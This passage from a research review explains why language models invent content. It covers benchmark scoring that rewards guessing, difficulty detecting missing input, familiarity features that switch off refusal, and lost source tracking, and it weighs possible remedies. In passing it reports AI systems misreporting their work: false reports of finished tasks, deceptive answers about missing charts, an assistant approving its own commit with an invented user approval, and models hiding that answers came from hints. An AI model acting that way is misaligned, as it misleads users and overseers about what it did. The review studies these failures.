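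Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. If a wrong answer costs a penalty, its average score for guessing is:

score for guessing = 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × penalty

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Score for "I don't know" | Guess only if more than |
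|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% sure |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 50% sure |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0 | 75% sure |
| 9 | −6.0 | 0 | 90% sure |

The last column is the penalty divided by one plus the penalty. Without a penalty, a guess always scores at least as well as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

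Scoring models by accuracy alone can distort a comparison. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), its o4-mini model got 24% of the questions right on a test of obscure facts, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. On accuracy, o4-mini scores two points higher. If each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −51 out of 100 and the newer model −4.

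Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether better scoring would encourage developers to reduce guessing. They gave the same test to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would drop it. When the question stated the scoring rules, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

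This is good evidence that ordinary scoring favours guessing. The experiment changed the prompts and the scoring but not the training, so it is weaker evidence that scoring caused any particular invention. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to preference training, where human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to an uncertain one.

The explanation fits cases where the model was asked a question it couldn't answer, such as the missing images, o3's prime number and the made-up citations. It may also fit false reports of finished work. It doesn't explain why a model would mention a meeting when the user only asked what to pack. Nobody asked about a meeting, so "I don't know" would not have been the honest alternative. Sarah and Jones Foods are just as hard to describe as guesses at an answer.

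### Absence is hard to detect

A person who opens an empty envelope notices at once that the letter is missing. Models seem much worse at noticing that something is missing than at spotting something that shouldn't be there.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Scores combined the share of missing items a model found with the share of its listed items that were actually missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the best average, 71.2 out of 100, but no model scored above 40 on the code changes.

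The researchers also tested whether three of the models could find added lines instead of missing ones. All three scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. Their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find missing lines.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text. Units called attention heads weight each earlier piece of text and combine the pieces accordingly, but a missing line leaves nothing to weight. When the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average.

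*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) describes a related limit in ordinary attention heads. A head's weights must add up to one, so it passes something on even when nothing in the text is relevant. Wang found that small models benefited from a mechanism that let their heads pass on nothing. The limit might help explain why a model fills gaps, but a head that outputs nothing is very different from an assistant that asks for a missing attachment.

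The models in AbsenceBench date from mid-2025 or earlier, but more recent work has found the same asymmetry in models that check other models' work. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of medical notes in which one note had a single error. They tested eight ways of using a language model as a judge and measured how often each gave the faulty note a lower score. The rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was something left out, where chance is 0.5. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the task itself may not explain the gap.

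*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports similar results for models that reviewed answer keys. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong answers that researchers had added, but only 10% to 38% of the right answers that researchers had deleted. The model that found the most deletions also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each correct key.

This explanation covers every row marked "only a gap" and the empty tool results that Claude Opus 4.8 filled in. It partly covers the planted objects, because nothing in a photo without a cat indicates that a cat is missing. It can't explain the blazer, which Claudius's instructions plainly contradicted. It also doesn't explain what a model puts in a gap, only why the model doesn't notice the gap.

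Training also seems to reduce the difficulty, at least when the whole input is missing. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on impossible tasks, and it gave deceptive answers about missing charts far less often than o3. A missing file is also easier to describe than one missing line in a poem, so AbsenceBench may exaggerate the problem for an assistant that has received no file.

### Familiarity switches off abstention

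A model whose training data covered Michael Jordan extensively should answer questions about him and decline questions about a player who never appeared in that data. To do that, it needs some way to tell the two cases apart.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied small versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Some features were active almost only for names the model could recall facts about, and others almost only for names it couldn't. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, a "known" feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and an "unknown" one to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

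The researchers then changed the strength of these features while the model answered 100 questions about unfamiliar names:

- Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player.
- Removing that feature's influence from the model made refusals much rarer.
- Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall. But when asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the model stopped refusing and invented facts about him.

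The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, summarises a related result from Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. That model refused by default, and features for known entities suppressed the refusal. A name that activates these features could therefore suppress the refusal even if the model lacks the information to answer.

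Newer work suggests that the switch controls less than this implies. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave Qwen3-1.7B a set of 784 questions, including some about obscure facts that had probably been in its training data. The model got two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong and refused none of them. All 147 of its refusals were for questions about events after its training, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. The mention of a year, rather than a lack of knowledge, seems to have triggered the refusals.

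Kazei also found directions in the model's internal activity that turned wrong answers into refusals. Pushing the activity along one of them could make every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third of the replies ended up as refusals, and in the rest the model went back to answering. Forcing the model to begin with the same words worked equally well. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. The direction therefore controlled how a reply began rather than what the model knew.

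Kazei found no separate feature for making things up. The model apparently answers as usual, but the fact is missing. *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a forum post about Llama 3.1 8B, describes a similar split, in which the model represents whether a question has an answer separately from whether it will abstain.

The familiarity explanation fits HALLUHARD's short questions very well, since models guessed more often about obscure real papers than about made-up ones. It fits Sarah and Dana much less well. In the experiments behind the explanation, the user supplied a name and the model had to recognise it, but nobody had given Claudius the name "Sarah". Those experiments also used players, films, songs and cities, so they don't show whether a model has a comparable feature for attachments or user messages.

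### Models lose track of where content came from

A model could also invent a reference, or keep repeating one, because it has no reliable record of which content came from the user, a file, a tool or itself. Li and colleagues' self-index is one such record, and many of the models they tested lacked it. Zhou and colleagues looked instead at whether models can tell a user what their answers depended on.

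To find out whether a hint had influenced an answer, the researchers asked the same question four more times without the hint. The hint had influenced the answer if the model gave the hinted answer at most once in those four attempts, and had made no difference if the model gave it at least three times. The model had to end each reply with a line naming any supplied information it had relied on.

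This table shows how often models credited the user's hint. Balanced accuracy averages the share of influential hints a model credited and the share of other hints it correctly left out. Random answers would score 0.50.

| Model | Credited a hint that mattered | Credited a hint that didn't | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
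| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven commercial models credited an influential hint 1% to 31% of the time, so they usually presented an answer taken from the hint as their own. They credited a hint that made no difference 0% to 9% of the time. GPT-5 mini credited nearly every hint, whether or not it made a difference, so its credits are no more informative.

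Zhou and colleagues developed a training method, CREDIT, to correct this. They collected a model's own replies, worked out which hints had mattered, rewrote only the last line of each reply to match, and trained the model on the result. On a separate set of questions, balanced accuracy for four small open models rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Much of that gain could come from noticing whether the answer matches the hint, which users can see for themselves. But when the researchers counted only answers that matched the hint, Qwen3-8B still improved from 0.49 to 0.77.

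After training with CREDIT, Qwen3-8B still made errors in about one in six replies. Training on users' hints alone made it worse at crediting tools, and even the full training barely helped with notes in the system prompt. CREDIT only teaches models to disclose the influence of hints and doesn't make them less dependent on hints.

Models may still have some record of their sources. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge hints in its private reasoning, it scored 0.74 there but 0.50 in the line that users see. Some information about the hints' influence was available to the model but didn't reach the answer.

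Losing track of a source best explains "that was your message", the remarks that VoxMem's models attached to the wrong speaker, and the wrong name that a memory system saved as a fact about the user. It could also explain why inventions persist. An agent that can't tell its own earlier update from a tool's result may keep reporting that its helpers are watching. But it doesn't explain how an invention starts. When Claude first wrote "Please deploy", there was no earlier source to lose track of.

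### Which remedies match which causes

None of the five explanations accounts for every case in the table, so no single remedy is likely to address them all. Four remedies follow fairly directly from the explanations.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Where it should help | Where it probably won't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward abstention | Guessing earns more than honesty | Missing images, obscure citations | Details nobody asked for |
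| Require quotations | Training text replaces the source | Summaries, medical notes, invented approvals | Claims about images or the outside world |
| Report what arrived | Gaps are easy to miss | Missing files, cancelled commands, stopped helpers | Sarah, Jones Foods |
| Mark roles clearly | The model loses track of sources | Automatic notices that look like user messages | Inventions with no earlier source |

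**Rewarding abstention** has the most research behind it. The method in *TruthRL* (2025) gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. During training, it compares several answers to the same question. If none is right, the uncertain ones score above average and the model learns to abstain. If one is right, it raises the average, which makes abstaining less favorable. *TIAR* (2026) cites a 19.1% reduction in hallucinations from this kind of reward.

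However, a fixed reward for abstaining can lead a model to abstain on everything, according to *KARL* (2026). Early in training, most groups of answers contain no right ones, so abstaining keeps earning the highest reward. Once the model always abstains, all its answers earn the same reward, so it can't learn that answering would sometimes be better. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents a theory of this kind of collapse.

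One solution is to vary the reward for abstaining from question to question. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns one minus the model's estimated chance of being right. If that chance is 80%, answering earns 0.8 on average and abstaining earns 0.2, while at 30% answering earns 0.3 and abstaining earns 0.7. A further correction lowers the reward for abstaining if the model starts to abstain too much and raises it if the model starts to abstain too little.

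Some researchers doubt that any training could eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can give the correct output for every possible input. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model doesn't have to answer everything. A program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. But it would be of little use as an assistant, so developers have to decide how much usefulness to give up for fewer inventions.

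**Requiring quotations** would let an ordinary program do the checking. If Claude Code had been required to quote the user's approval before publishing the article with the typos, a search of the user's messages would have found no such words. The search must cover only the user's messages, because the quotation did appear in Claude's own. Telling a model to rely on the source is not enough, since that kind of instruction made mirages more common in Asadi and colleagues' tests.

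The closest measured result comes from Fox and colleagues, who had a model list the facts in a consultation and then look for each one in the note. One version detected 24.6% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single-step version detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both did better than the ordinary judges, which flagged incomplete notes no more reliably than complete ones, but both still missed most of the incomplete notes.

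**Reporting what arrived** is probably the easiest remedy, since the software can already detect whether a file uploaded or a command ran. It can insert "no attachments received" or "cancelled, no output" where the model's input would otherwise be blank. The markers in AbsenceBench show that this can help a lot. The message has to be accurate, though, since falsely reporting an attachment made mirages more common. The model also has to act on the message, which o3 often failed to do when its browsing tools were broken.

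There is no comparable before-and-after figure for **clearer role marking**. Qwen3.8-27B recognised far fewer of its own messages after a small formatting change, so formatting evidently matters for some models. CREDIT could complement better labels by training a model to report which of its labelled sources it used.

The familiarity explanation has not yet led to a good remedy. Strengthening a model's feature for unknown names also makes the model cautious about famous people, and when only the opening words of a response are a refusal, the model often goes on to answer anyway.

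### Do models ground, or only sound as if they do?

When Claude Code approved its own commit, it wrote both sides of a grounding exchange. This raises the question of whether models ever do more than imitate such exchanges.

On one view, they don't. Models learned from records of people who were keeping track of a shared conversation, and they reproduce the acknowledgements, questions and apologies in those records without doing the work behind them. If this is right, three things should follow:

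- A model's grounding acts should depend on the wording and format of a conversation more than on what the parties have agreed.
- An apology should have little effect on what the model writes later.
- A model should be able to produce the form of an act without its substance.

There is evidence for all three. Preference-trained models asked questions at different points than people do, Opus 4.8 withdrew its report of the hidden attack and then repeated it, and Kazei's model could open with a refusal and then answer anyway.

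On the opposing view, a model grounds whenever it keeps track of what is known or agreed and uses this in its replies. Clark and Brennan's account of grounding doesn't require any particular inner experience. If the opposing view is right, researchers should find internal states that track what is known or agreed, changing those states should change the model's behaviour, and corrections should last when the wording changes.

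The first two predictions have some support. Features for unknown names affect whether a model refuses, and the self-index affects which player some models take themselves to be in a guessing game. GPT-5.1's lower confidence with Lisa in the block-building game also fits, although the model did nothing to establish what she meant.

Each side can explain the other's evidence. A very good imitation of grounded talk would need some internal record of who said what, and people who ground their conversations still forget corrections. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "grounding" should mean. The prediction about lasting corrections is more useful because the two sides expect different results.

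A researcher could use the invented meeting with Dana to test whether a correction lasts. The assistant mentions the meeting, the user replies that there is no meeting and nobody called Dana, and the assistant apologizes. Fifty messages later, after the conversation has moved on to other subjects, the user asks for a plan for Thursday. The researcher runs this many times, varying the correction's wording and format, and many times with an unrelated message in place of the correction. If the plan never includes Dana after a correction, the correction has become part of something that works like common ground. If the plan includes her about as often as it does without a correction, the assistant's apology was only what people tend to write at that point.

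The answer may well differ between models, as it did for the self-index. It may also differ within one model, whose later replies could be right that Dana doesn't exist but wrong about who said so.
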